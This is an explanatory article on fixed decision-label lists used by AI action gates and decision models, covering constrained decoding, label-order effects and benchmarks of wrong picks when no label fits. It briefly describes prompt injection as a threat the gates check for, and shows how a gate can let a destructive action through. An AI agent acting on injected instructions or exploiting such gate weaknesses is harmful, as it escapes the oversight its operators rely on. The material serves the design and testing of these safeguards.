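# Fixed lists of decision labels for AI systems, and what happens to cases that fit none of them

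## Closed lists of decisions and the cases they leave out

A closed label set is a list of permitted answers that someone writes before seeing the cases they will apply to. A form with five boxes for marital status has one, and so does a mail filter that can return only "spam" or "not spam". Many AI systems now work this way. Software asks a model a question, supplies the possible answers, and accepts no others.

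A closed list of labels works well when every case has a correct label on it. Sometimes no label on the list is correct for a case (a misfit case), but the system still has to return one. If misfit cases keep coming up, the list is missing a category.

Cases that fit no label do the most damage where a label triggers an action, and AI agents have made such places more common. In an AI agent, a language model chooses steps and carries them out through software tools, such as editing code, running commands, sending email or issuing refunds. Microsoft gives its Azure SRE Agent tools, a place to execute code and access to production systems, which are the ones customers use. The company limits the agent's permissions and requires human approval for any change to those systems. After running the agent for a year, Microsoft concluded that restriction is only part of the solution, because the authority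 that makes an agent useful also makes it risky.

A gate is a check that decides whether an agent's proposed action may run. Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026), a post on one of the company's developer blogs, describes a gate for an agent that cannot call tools itself. The agent submits a proposed action, and the gate passes three pieces of text to a model: the user's task, the context the agent read while planning, and the proposed action. In the post's example, the task is to refund a damaged item that cost $45, the order record in the context confirms the price, and the agent proposes a refund of $450. Keeping the task separate from the context helps the model tell whether an action follows from the user's request or from something the agent read, such as instructions hidden in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection.

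The model then answers five closed questions. Three are yes-or-no questions about whether the action is in scope, whether it is destructive, and whether it comes from injected instructions. In the other two, the model rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical and gives a verdict of allow, ask human or block. It returns all its answers as probabilities, which ordinary code compares with thresholds to choose one of the same three verdicts. Dreadnode, an AI security company, documents a gate with nearly the same list of outcomes (allow, deny and ask).

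### The case for closing the list

The obvious alternative is to ask a second language model whether the action is safe and let it answer in free text. A person could use a reply such as "Probably fine, though keep a copy first," but a program can't use it directly. The program can do only a few things at this point, such as run the command or not run it, so somebody has to write code that maps every possible reply to one of them. Both designs therefore contain a closed list, but with free text the list is undeclared and sits inside the parsing code, where few people will look. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the documentation for one of the models described below, makes the related complaint that developers who need a judgment for their code end up forcing a text generator to give structured answers and then parsing the results.

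A closed list also limits the harm a bad answer can do. A hidden instruction may mislead the model into answering "allow" instead of "block", which is serious, but the answer cannot contain a new command. CodeReport Global's *Cloudflare Clef Decision Models* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends keeping the list of permitted actions in the code and never inferring an agent's permissions from a label.

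Operators can also count labels, which they can't do with paragraphs of explanation. They can calculate what share of last week's database commands the gate blocked, compare it with the week before, and inspect every blocked command. Counting also makes testing simpler, because a tester can write down the right label for each of a thousand cases and count how many the system labels differently.

Probabilities add another kind of control. Microsoft contrasts the word "probably" with a number such as 0.94, which code can compare with a threshold, log and audit. The sample program in CodeReport Global's guide sends an incident to a person when the most likely option has a probability below 0.80. The guide advises setting a separate threshold for each action, so that a company can demand more certainty before deleting a table than before resending an email.

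Speed and price may matter more than any of this. Having a person approve every step defeats most of the purpose of an agent, and a second language model adds seconds of delay and further expense. Microsoft reports a median response time of about 85 milliseconds for its own model, fast enough to check every tool call. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes an engineer at Datadog, a monitoring company that scores the risk of agent-written commands before running them. In Datadog's comparison with frontier models, the API's 95th-percentile response time was 40 times faster, at comparable accuracy. A customer's remark in a launch announcement is weak evidence for the exact multiple, but outside studies also report fast responses. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of the first such model's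 release. Most of the reported median response times for that model were between about 0.15 and 0.45 seconds, and several studies found fees tens to hundreds of times lower than those of frontier models. In one case, however, storing the answers to repeated requests removed nearly all of the speed advantage. Without a coarse check on every action, many teams would realistically leave most actions unchecked.

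### Decision models

Since September 2026 several companies have offered models built for closed questions. These decision models return a probability for each option the caller supplies and write no text. The start-up TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, in mid-September and called it a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare followed on October 1 with Clef and Clef-flash, which its *Introducing Clef* (2026) presents as open-source models for classification and use inside agents. OpenAI released its Decisions API, built with its GPT-6 Luna model, in early October and made it generally available on October 22. By early November Microsoft was offering Microsoft-Decision-1, the model behind its gate.

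The interface is much the same in all four. The caller sends a state, meaning the text or data to judge, together with one or more questions of three types:

- A yes/no question returns one number between 0 and 1, the probability that a statement is true. TypeSafe calls this a "noul", short for Bernoulli, and OpenAI calls it a "predicate".
- A choice question selects one option from the caller's list, usually with a probability for every option.
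- A score question places the state on an ordered scale whose levels the caller describes.

Jev evaluates all the questions in a request in parallel and in isolation, so one answer cannot influence another. TypeSafe AI advises developers to keep each question narrow enough for a knowledgeable person to judge in a few seconds, and to combine the answers in code.

| Model | Input | Price per million input tokens | Reported response time | Source |
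|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Text | $0.042 | 70 to 500 ms | Tang and Zheng |
| Clef | Text, images | $0.24 | 209 ms median (Clef-flash: 39 ms) | CodeReport Global |
| GPT-6 Luna, through the Decisions API | Text, images | $0.10 | Under 280 ms for 95% of calls at one customer | *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Text | $0.042 | 85 ms median | Microsoft |

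(Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text. The times come from the makers and their customers, who measured them under different conditions.)

For misfit cases, one property of the interface matters more than the rest. As Tang and Zheng define these models, the options close at the moment of the request. A caller may write a new list for every call, which a conventional classifier, with labels fixed in training, does not allow. Within the call, however, the probabilities cover exactly the options on the list. For a choice question with *n* options,

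p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = 1.

If none of the labels is right, the probabilities of the wrong ones still add up to one, so no probability is left over to show that a label is missing. (Engineers can also restrict ordinary language models to a list through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required format.) If a caller instead asks a separate yes/no question about each label, the resulting numbers need not add up to one, and all of them can be low.

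In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), wrote that Jev never makes type errors and "can't hallucinate". The guarantee means that every answer will be on the list, but the answer can still be wrong. Tang and Zheng mention one small system whose output matched the required format 100% of the time but was accurate only 55.4% of the time. They also found no sign so far that the typed interface itself improves accuracy. On harder material, Jev trailed stronger language models, for example by 5.8 percentage points on a test of reading contracts.

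In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, the software developer Willison (2026) worried instead that Jev returns only numbers, whereas a language model can at least offer a justification, however unreliable. If Jev marks a message as spam, its output doesn't show which part of the message was responsible. A decision model also can't state that the listed options are wrong, because it doesn't produce text.

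### Lists that cover every case

A list of labels is exhaustive if it contains at least one correct label for every possible case, and mutually exclusive if it contains at most one. A choice question makes sense only on the assumption that the list has both properties, so that each case has exactly one correct label.

Microsoft's examples of how agents go wrong include an agent that is asked to delete old logs (the records that programs keep of their own activity) and proposes to delete every log on the machine. "Block" is clearly the right decision there. The case is harder if the agent proposes to delete only the old logs, as the user asked, but no other copy exists and someone may need them later to trace a fault or a break-in. The disk is nearly full, and no hidden instruction is involved. The right answer is "allow once a copy has been made", but the gate can return only "allow" or "block".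 "Allow" would destroy the logs, while "block" would leave the disk filling up and record a reasonable request as refused.

A defender of the two-label list can reasonably reply that the gate evaluates only the action as proposed, and that "block" is correct because deletion without a copy should not run. More generally, a designer can make any list exhaustive by defining one label as "everything else". Whether this reply succeeds depends on what "block" does. By default, a denial from Dreadnode's gate returns a reason to the agent, which then plans again and may propose copying the logs first, so "block" means "not like this". In a system where a block ends the matter, it means "this must not happen", which is wrong here because the logs can be deleted once they are copied. Whether a case fits the list therefore depends on what the system does with each label as well as on how the labels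 are worded.

Microsoft's third outcome, "ask human", sends the case to a person, who can order the copy. It is a form of abstention, which means declining to choose a substantive label. However, the label does not mention a copy, and the person sees the case only if the system chooses that label. In Dreadnode's gate, "ask" applies to capabilities that the written policy has marked for asking, and the default under uncertainty is to deny, so the gate would tend to deny a case that nobody foresaw.

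Microsoft's separate questions help somewhat more. The answers can identify an action that is in scope, destructive and free of injected instructions, and an engineer could write a rule to make a copy before running it. But the engineer would have to think of the case beforehand, just as someone writing a complete list would.

### Four situations that look alike

Suppose the gate returns 0.52 for "allow" and 0.48 for "block". Several different situations could produce those figures, and each needs a different fix.

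The first possibility is that no label fits, as with the uncopied logs. More information would not help, because the facts are already clear and the list lacks the answer they support. Someone has to change the list or handle the case outside it.

Several labels may also fit the same case. CodeReport Global's guide contains an example, apparently by accident. The state includes the name of the payments service and a report that checkout has failed for every customer for an hour. The model must choose which team owns the first response, and the options include billing, defined as "Payments, invoices, refunds", and platform, defined as "Outages, deployment, infrastructure". A payments outage fits both, but the list has no rule of precedence and doesn't allow the model to return two labels.

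Sometimes the gate lacks the information to choose a label. For example, a company's policy may be to allow deletion if last night's backup succeeded and to block it otherwise. One of the two labels is correct, but the text sent to the gate does not mention backups. The list needs no change, but a person or a system has to check whether the backup succeeded.

The labels may also be unclear. If the policy permits deleting "old" logs and does not define "old", two engineers with the same facts can disagree about a log from six weeks ago. The remedy is a better definition, though that may not be enough for a model that also responds to the label's name. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment in which Sun and colleagues swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two definitions. After the swap, Jev's area under the curve, which measures how well it separates the two kinds of case, fell from 0.815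 to 0.581, where 0.5 is chance.

Not all such cases produce probabilities near the middle. Models often choose a wrong label with some confidence. Tang and Zheng cite one test of calling software tools in which Jev's wrong calls had a mean confidence of 0.778. The label and its probability are not enough to identify the repair. For the logs, someone has to check whether a backup exists, what the policy means by "old", and whether the gate could have returned the right answer.

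## How software confines a model to the listed options

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then draws one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a step before the draw. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted answer, sets the probability of all others to zero (masking), and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one (renormalization). Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, attribute the method's wide use in commercial and open-source tools to its simplicity.

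Developers mostly use the method through a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields an answer must have and the values each field may take. The answer usually comes back as JSON, a common text format for exchanging data between programs. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, constrained decoding makes every answer match the schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes an equivalent feature that rules out any value missing from the caller's list and allows up to 1,000 listed values per schema.

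### What the mask removes

Let π(z | h) be the probability that the model gives to token z after the text h, which includes the prompt and anything written so far. Let A(h) be the set of tokens that can still lead to a permitted answer. The software then draws the next token from

q(z | h) = π(z | h) / α(h) if z is in A(h), and 0 otherwise,

where α(h) is the sum of π(a | h) over all tokens a in A(h).

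*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) defines the feasible mass, α(h), as the total probability the model placed on permitted tokens before the mask removed all others.

In the example of the agent that proposes to delete the only copy of old logs, suppose for simplicity that every possible answer is a single token. The model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "allow once a copy has been made", 0.06 to "allow" and 0.04 to "block". Only the last two are on the list, so the feasible mass is 0.10. Dividing by it turns 0.06 into 0.60 and 0.04 into 0.40, and the output omits the 0.90.

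Suppose a model gives 0.06 to "allow", 0.04 to "block" and the other 0.90 to answers that are not on the list. Renormalization divides the two listed probabilities by their sum, the feasible mass of 0.10, so the program receives 0.60 and 0.40. It would receive the same numbers in an ordinary close call, where the model gave 0.60 to "allow" and 0.40 to "block" from the start and the feasible mass was 1. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines could record the feasible mass before discarding it, and a low value looks like a natural warning that a label is missing.

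Feasible mass, the probability a model gives to the tokens the schema permits, is often low for reasons unrelated to the case. Reddy and colleagues point out that a model about to answer in prose gives most of its probability to openings such as "Ok", which leaves little for the curly bracket that must open a JSON object. In their small worked example, the feasible mass never rose above 0.53 and was close to zero for the first few tokens, although the schema permitted any answer. An operator would therefore have to measure it at the point where the model chooses the label. Even there, the missing probability might belong to "permit" or "yes", which mean the same as a listed label, so a low value is only a reason for a person to review the case.

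### Distortion among the permitted answers

When each answer is a single token, the mask preserves the ratios between the permitted answers' probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 become 0.60 and 0.40. Most labels are longer than one token, and masking can then change the ratios too.

Suppose the list contains "ask_human" and "block". For the first token, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "ask", 0.3 to "block", and 0.2 to tokens that can't begin either answer. The token "block" is already a complete answer, but after "ask" the model would continue to "ask_human" only 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, it would give an unlisted answer such as "ask the agent to copy the logs first".

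The mask allows "ask" because a permitted answer begins with it. The software therefore selects "ask" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%. The mask then blocks every continuation except "_human", so the gate returns "ask_human" 62.5% of the time.

Suppose instead the software had let the model write freely many times and kept only the answers on the list. The model would have written "ask_human" with probability 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and "block" with probability 0.3, so "ask_human" would make up 0.01 / 0.31, or 3.2%, of the kept answers. That is the correct conditional probability, and masking token by token overstates it about twentyfold.

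The extra probability came from the unlisted answers that start with the same word. In this example the error is on the cautious side, but if the label were "allow_deletion" and the model gave most of its probability to "allow once a copy has been made", the same arithmetic would let the deletion through most of the time. When a case fits none of the labels, the probability can shift to whichever label starts with the same few letters as the missing one, whatever the two labels mean.

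This analysis comes from Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. Grammar-aligned decoding is their name for sampling that keeps to the permitted outputs and also preserves the model's own proportions among them. It requires one more factor at each step:

Q(z | h) ∝ P(z | h) · c(h, z).

Here P(z | h) is the model's probability for the next token, and c(h, z) is the probability that the model would produce a permitted output if it continued without constraints after z. Park and colleagues call c(h, z) the expected future grammaticality. In the example it is 0.02 for "ask" and 1 for "block". Ordinary masking in effect sets it to 1 for every token that could still lead to a permitted output, however unlikely that output is.

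In one demonstration of the effect, a model called Mixtral was asked for a string of zeros and ones that ends in a 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When its output was restricted to five-digit strings that begin with a 1, plus the single string 00000, only 30% of the outputs ended in a 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and once it had started with a 0, the mask allowed only 00000.

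Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured the gap between masked and correct sampling on small sets of JSON answers, each with 3 to 24 permitted strings. They used the total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For the model Qwen3-8B, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. (It is about 0.59 in the "ask_human" example.) They also proved that masking is exact at a given step only when the extra factor has the same value for every token the mask permits.

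For complicated formats such as programming languages, that factor is very hard to compute. Park and colleagues' method estimates it from repeated samples, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that the method can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. The factor is much easier to compute for a list of labels, because the software can go through every label. Nie and colleagues computed the exact correction for sets of up to 2,000 strings, and the gap vanished. A developer with four labels can multiply the token probabilities within each label to get its full probability, then divide each result by the total. This restores the right proportions between the listed labels, but the probability of the unlisted answers, 0.69 in the example, is still lost.

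### The dispute over accuracy

A mask can also force a model to produce text it would otherwise rarely write. In 2026, several groups tested whether this makes the model's answers worse, and they reached different conclusions, largely because they compared different things.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each worked through 1,000 short problems, once with a prompt that asked for JSON and once with a mask that enforced it. The mask raised the share of outputs that matched the schema from 61.5% to 100%. The share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, although one of the three models did better with the mask. Ray then had one of the models turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid in both conditions, but the share that a checking program accepted as correct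 fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with the mask. Nearly all the errors under the mask were wrong meeting lengths. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced a 180-minute entry, which calendar software would have accepted.

Reddy and colleagues attribute losses of this kind to low feasible mass. They measure the distortion at each step as the logarithm of 1/α, which is zero when the model would have written a permitted token anyway, and add it up over the answer. In one of their examples, a model was asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x. The answer is 14, but the masked model returned 27, the value of the bracket. Their remedy, draft-conditioned decoding, lets the model write a draft with no restrictions. The software then adds the draft to the prompt and applies the mask to the final answer. Across six models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems, average accuracy rose from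 32.9% under ordinary masking to 43.5%. Some of that gain may come from the room the draft gives the model to work through the problem, rather than from reducing the mask's distortion.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of the mask from that of requesting a format by comparing free text with a prompt that asks for a format, then adding the mask to the same prompt. In six open-weight models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, only three showed it under the mask alone. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and reports significant effects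 only on tasks that strain a model's capacity.

In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues argued that constraints often help. They held the prompt and the expected format fixed and found that masked decoding matched or beat unmasked decoding. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from what they call validity constraints, which use knowledge about the task to rule out impossible answers. For instance, one task was to join the last letters of four words, so the mask permitted only four-letter answers.

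Ray's calendar result is puzzling because all of the calendar entries were already valid without the mask, and a mask changes nothing if it permits the text that the model would have written anyway. Something else probably differed between the two conditions, such as the prompt, or details of spacing and field order that the mask enforced but the validity check ignored. On balance, the matched comparisons are better evidence about the mask's effect. Ray's figures still show what can go wrong when a developer switches a small model to an enforced schema and monitors only the share of valid outputs.

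For misfit cases, the most useful part of the dispute is a proof by Nguyen and colleagues. Let Y* be the correct answer, and let Z₁, …, Z_T be the feasible mass at each step on the way to it. With the prompt and any preceding reasoning held fixed,

P(Y* with the mask) = P(Y* without the mask) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T).

The feasible mass is never more than 1, so the mask cannot make a correct listed answer less likely. It makes that answer more likely whenever it removes any probability at a step in generating it. In the log example, if "block" were correct, the mask would raise its probability from 0.04 to 0.40.

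The proof assumes that the correct answer is permitted, and Nguyen and colleagues note that this assumption fails when a constraint excludes the correct answer because of what it means. If the correct answer is "allow once a copy has been made", the mask lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0 because it isn't on the list. The same mask applied to the same probabilities therefore helps or ruins the answer depending on whether the list includes the correct one. The accuracy figures in this dispute all come from problems whose correct answer the format could express, so they don't show how often a constrained model goes wrong when the correct answer is missing from its list.

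### Refusals, empty values and forced tool calls

Commercial interfaces let a model leave the schema in one situation, when it refuses a request. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that the launch version added a separate refusal value to the response, so that a model could still turn down an unsafe request and the calling program could detect it. OpenAI's current guide still has a "refusal" field outside the caller's schema. For Claude models, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists "refusal" among the values of a field that records why the model stopped writing.

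A developer can easily miss these signals. Anthropic warns that a refusal returns the same success status code as any other answer, so a team that monitors only error rates will not see it. The response also identifies the policy category behind the refusal.

These exits exist for safety. A request to decide whether an agent may delete some old logs isn't dangerous, so it doesn't trigger a refusal. The refusal field stays empty, and the gate returns "allow" or "block". OpenAI's guide covers cases that don't fit the schema separately, in its section on handling user input. It warns that the model will always try to follow the schema and may invent values if the input is unrelated to it. The guide recommends using the prompt to specify what the model should return in such cases, for example empty values or a set sentence.

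By default, a schema gives the model no way to report that no value fits. OpenAI requires developers to mark every field as required, and the model returns a value for each one. To make a field optional, a developer has to include null, meaning "no value", among its permitted types. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer found a meaningless value in a field meant for an email address. A reply suggested that the request had contained no text to extract from, and advised adding a second permitted form of answer with a name such as "insufficient_info". The caller's program could then detect the failure instead of storing nonsense. This second form is a residual label, and the model may still not choose it when it should.

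How often a model picks an empty value also depends on how the developer arranges the form. Choo and Hong (2026), in *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding*, had two models sort 1,441 comments from users of hospital software into seven themes. The models gave each comment a main theme and then either a second theme or "NONE". One model answered "NONE" for 96% of the comments and the other for 54%. When the form required the models to list every relevant theme before choosing the main one, the rates fell to 40% and 0.6%. Adding instructions to the prompt lowered them further, to 19% and zero. People who labelled 150 of the comments found a single theme in between 17% and 41% of them, so the second model was assigning second themes too often. It gave one even to a comment that read only "XAI". These are not misfit cases, because "NONE" here means only that there is no second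 theme, but the result is a reason to doubt that adding an empty value to a schema determines how the model will use it.

Developers can also confine a model by forcing it to call a tool. Normally an agent chooses whether to call a tool or reply in text, and a text reply can point out that the request makes no sense. *Claude structured output*, a third-party guide, describes a setting that removes this choice by naming one tool that Claude must call. Programmers use it to get structured data reliably, since a tool call's inputs have their own schema. Anthropic also offers a strict mode, which guarantees that the tool's name and inputs match that schema. With both settings on, a gate built as a tool with a single "verdict" field will receive a verdict about any text, even an empty one.

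### How the list changes the odds

As described so far, the list filters probabilities that the model has already computed. If the model reads the list before answering, as decision models do, the list may also affect the probabilities the model computes.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is on the list. If "allow" is twice as likely as "block", it should still be twice as likely after someone adds "resize the disk". A mask that limits the model to the listed one-token answers meets this condition as long as the prompt stays the same, because it divides every remaining probability by the same number.

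People often violate the condition, sometimes for good reason. In a standard example from transport research, a traveller is equally likely to go by car or by red bus. If the bus company paints half of its buses blue, the condition requires car, red bus and blue bus to have equal shares. This cuts the car's share from a half to a third, although a sensible traveller would go by car as often as before.

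Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested the condition on Jev, the first of the decision models, with 299,463 calls. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, test items and analysis code before taking any measurements. The items were customer requests and news stories from three public datasets, each with a known correct label. They used a preliminary run to find the strongest wrong label for each item. They then asked Jev to choose between that label and the correct one, first with only those two options and then with a third added.

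The added option was one of five kinds: a topic from an unrelated field, a random label from the same dataset, a label similar to the correct one, a label similar to the rival, or a paraphrase of the rival. Rajput and colleagues measured the change in the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the rival's. Jev gives slightly different numbers for identical requests, so they repeated the calls and subtracted this noise. They also averaged over the order of the options. The main analysis covers only items on which both labels had received a probability of at least 0.05, roughly a quarter of the total.

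Every kind of added option shifted the log-odds. In the two main datasets, the typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.3 moves a probability of 0.70 down to 0.63 or up to 0.76. Even the unrelated topic had an effect, although it received at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding an option changed Jev's top choice for 5 to 6% of all banking requests, or 15% when the option was a paraphrase, whereas repeating the same call changed it for about 1%.

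Adding a label similar to the rival took probability mainly from the rival, and adding a paraphrase of the rival did so more strongly. With the paraphrase added, the correct label's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, and the paraphrase took about a third of the combined probability of the rival and itself. In this respect, Jev is closer to the sensible traveller than to the strict condition. If a designer lists both "block" and "deny", the two labels are still likely to split their probability unevenly, so both may fall short of a threshold that "block" alone would have passed.

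Longer lists produced larger shifts. Rajput and colleagues extended the list to as many as 255 options, filling it either with labels from the same field or mostly unrelated ones:

| Options on the list | Typical shift, unrelated labels | Typical shift, related labels | Accuracy, unrelated labels | Accuracy, related labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 84.7% | 85.5% |
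| 128 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4% | 83.9% |

Accuracy hardly changes until the list is very long, but the probabilities change much sooner. A developer who checks only whether Jev picks the right label would therefore notice little. At 255 options, a shift of up to one unit of log-odds in either direction could move a probability of 0.70 to anywhere from 0.46 to 0.86.

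Results from two other models help explain the shift. Kev-4B, which scores each option separately and then normalizes, shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03 when an option was added. A general language model that had all the options in its prompt shifted by 0.70 to 1.10. Jev's shift lies between theirs, which suggests that it also takes the other options into account when scoring each one, although Rajput and colleagues did not test the mechanism directly. Independent scoring lost more accuracy on long lists. When the number of options for the contested items rose from two to 255, most of them unrelated, Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 57.8%, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%.

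The influence does not extend from one question to another. Adding as many as 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.0006, which supports TypeSafe AI's statement that Jev answers each question in isolation.

Because of this isolation, a caller can ask a separate yes/no question about each label and get numbers that don't depend on the list. When Rajput and colleagues added options, up to 128, the ratios between those answers moved by less than 0.02. But choosing the label with the highest "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than asking an ordinary choice question. With 128 options, the gap was 15.6 points, with 69.3% correct for the separate questions and 84.9% for the choice question.

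That is a large loss of accuracy if every case has a correct label. When no label fits, the separate questions have an advantage that the accuracy figures don't measure, because their scores can all be low. The experiment can't show whether the scores really are low in such cases, because Rajput and colleagues left out the requests in one dataset that belong to none of its categories. They suggest using the choice question to pick an answer and the yes/no questions to get comparable scores. A gate could do both in a single call.

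These results mean that a threshold set for one list does not carry over to another. Suppose a gate with the labels "allow" and "block" runs an action if the probability of "allow" reaches 0.80, and it returns 0.82 for a certain deletion. The operator then adds "ask human". Even if the new label receives almost no probability, a shift of 0.3 against "allow" lowers its probability to 0.77, and the gate no longer runs the deletion. A shift the other way would let through actions that used to fall just short. An operator who adds a missing category therefore also has to reset the thresholds of the old labels. Callers who write a new list for every request, as decision models allow, have no fixed list to set a threshold for.

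The effect may be larger or smaller in other settings. Rajput and colleagues tested one version of one model on sorting short texts, and they gave it only the names of the labels, whereas a gate would normally also define what "block" covers. Their four experiments cost $6.79 in fees, so operators can afford to repeat the measurement with the labels and definitions their own gate uses.

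## What models choose when none of the options is right

Rajput and colleagues tested only cases with a correct label on the list, but other researchers have tested cases where no label is correct. They usually take an ordinary test question, delete the correct answer from the options and ask the question again.

*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) introduced an early test of this kind, the Know-No benchmark. It has three tasks: sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents, answering multiple-choice questions about children's stories, and deciding which of four equations belongs in a gap in a scientific paper. The researchers removed the correct label and tried three prompts. One listed "none-of-them" among the options, one mentioned it only in the instructions, and one gave no hint that the answer might be missing.

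On the stories, GPT-4 chose the right answer 98.7% of the time when it was on the list. When the right answer was removed, GPT-4 chose the "none-of-them" option in 80.2% of cases, and without any hint it objected in only 41.3%. People scored between 93% and 97% under all three prompts. On the bank messages, GPT-4's score fell from 69.4% to 1.8% when the right label was removed, even with "none-of-them" on the list. Some of the 77 intents on that list are similar, so some of the labels it chose instead may have been defensible.

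Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design. Later studies often mix in cases whose correct label is still on the list, which lets researchers measure two kinds of error. The wrong-pick rate is the share of cases with no correct label on the list in which the model still chose a substantive label. The false-abstention rate is the share of cases with a correct label on the list in which the model declined to choose. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that answered "none" to everything would have a wrong-pick rate of zero.

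### How often models pick a wrong label

When an American court cites an earlier case, it often adds a short statement of what that case decided, called the holding. The CaseHOLD dataset removes this statement from a passage and offers five holdings, one of which is the original. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) added a sixth option, that none of the five is right. It also replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case in 1,670 randomly chosen items out of the 5,314 in the test set.

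Four decision models and six generative models answered every item. The generative models ran on their lowest reasoning settings, and structured output confined them to the listed options. The last column of the table is the share of misfit items on which a model correctly answered "none", minus its false-abstention rate. It shows how much more often the model answered "none" when no other option was right than when one was.

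| Model | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate | Extra "none" answers when the holding was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 43.7 points |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 41.0% | 9.5% | 49.5 points |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 56.5% | 1.8% | 41.7 points |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 29.7 points |
| *Generative models* | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 58.0 points |
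| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | 31.4 points |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% | 27.2 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 30.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 16.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 12.3 points |

Seven of the ten models picked a wrong holding in more than half of the items that had no correct holding. Jev did so least often, but it also answered "none" to a quarter of the items that had a correct holding, so part of its low rate comes from answering "none" more often in general. Gemini 3.8 Flash was best at telling the two kinds of item apart.

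Accuracy on the original five-option test would not have revealed these differences. pplx-decider scored 88.1% and Gemini 88.2%, and pplx-decider cost about one fifty-fifth as much. But when none of the options was right, pplx-decider picked a wrong holding in 56.5% of items, compared with 37.8% for Gemini.

The decision models' probabilities contained more information than their choices. An operator can treat an item as a misfit whenever the probability of "none" passes a threshold, even if another option scores higher. With a threshold that raised its false-abstention rate to Gemini's 4.2%, pplx-decider recognized 57.7% of misfit items instead of 43.5%.

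Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one, and sending every other item to a person. On the 3,720 items in this comparison, the share that ended in a wrong citation fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while the share sent to a person even though the correct holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added about 1% to the cost. The share of correct outcomes barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%, but misfit items sent to a person count as correct here even though someone still has to deal with them.

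Requiring two models to agree works only if they make different mistakes. In one item that Demir reproduces, all six generative models chose the same wrong holding, so checking one against another would not have caught the error. Three of the four decision models answered "none".

If the list has no "none" option, a case that fits none of the labels can still produce a high top probability. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave decision models lists with no correct choice. In some cases, the request called for a software tool, but none of the ten on offer was suitable. Jev and Liquid AI's d1 chose an option from every list. Their top choices had a mean probability between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and dataset, whereas an even split over ten options would give each one 0.10. A threshold of 0.80, like the one in CodeReport Global's sample program, would therefore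 let some of these answers through.

### Right choices and failed rejections

With legal passages, it is hard to tell whether a model failed to notice that the right answer was missing or did not understand the question. The two are easier to tell apart in arithmetic. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) gave Jev sums of the form *a* + *b* − *c* with three candidate answers and a "None" option. One sum was 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641. When the candidates were 639, 642 and 644, Jev chose 639 instead of "None".

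Across 100 such problems, Jev picked the correct number 99% of the time when it was on the menu. When it was missing, Jev chose "None" 7% of the time. Zhong and colleagues then changed one part of the test at a time:

| Test on the same 100 sums | Correct, answer on the menu | Correct, answer missing |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, ordinary menu with "None" | 99% | 7% |
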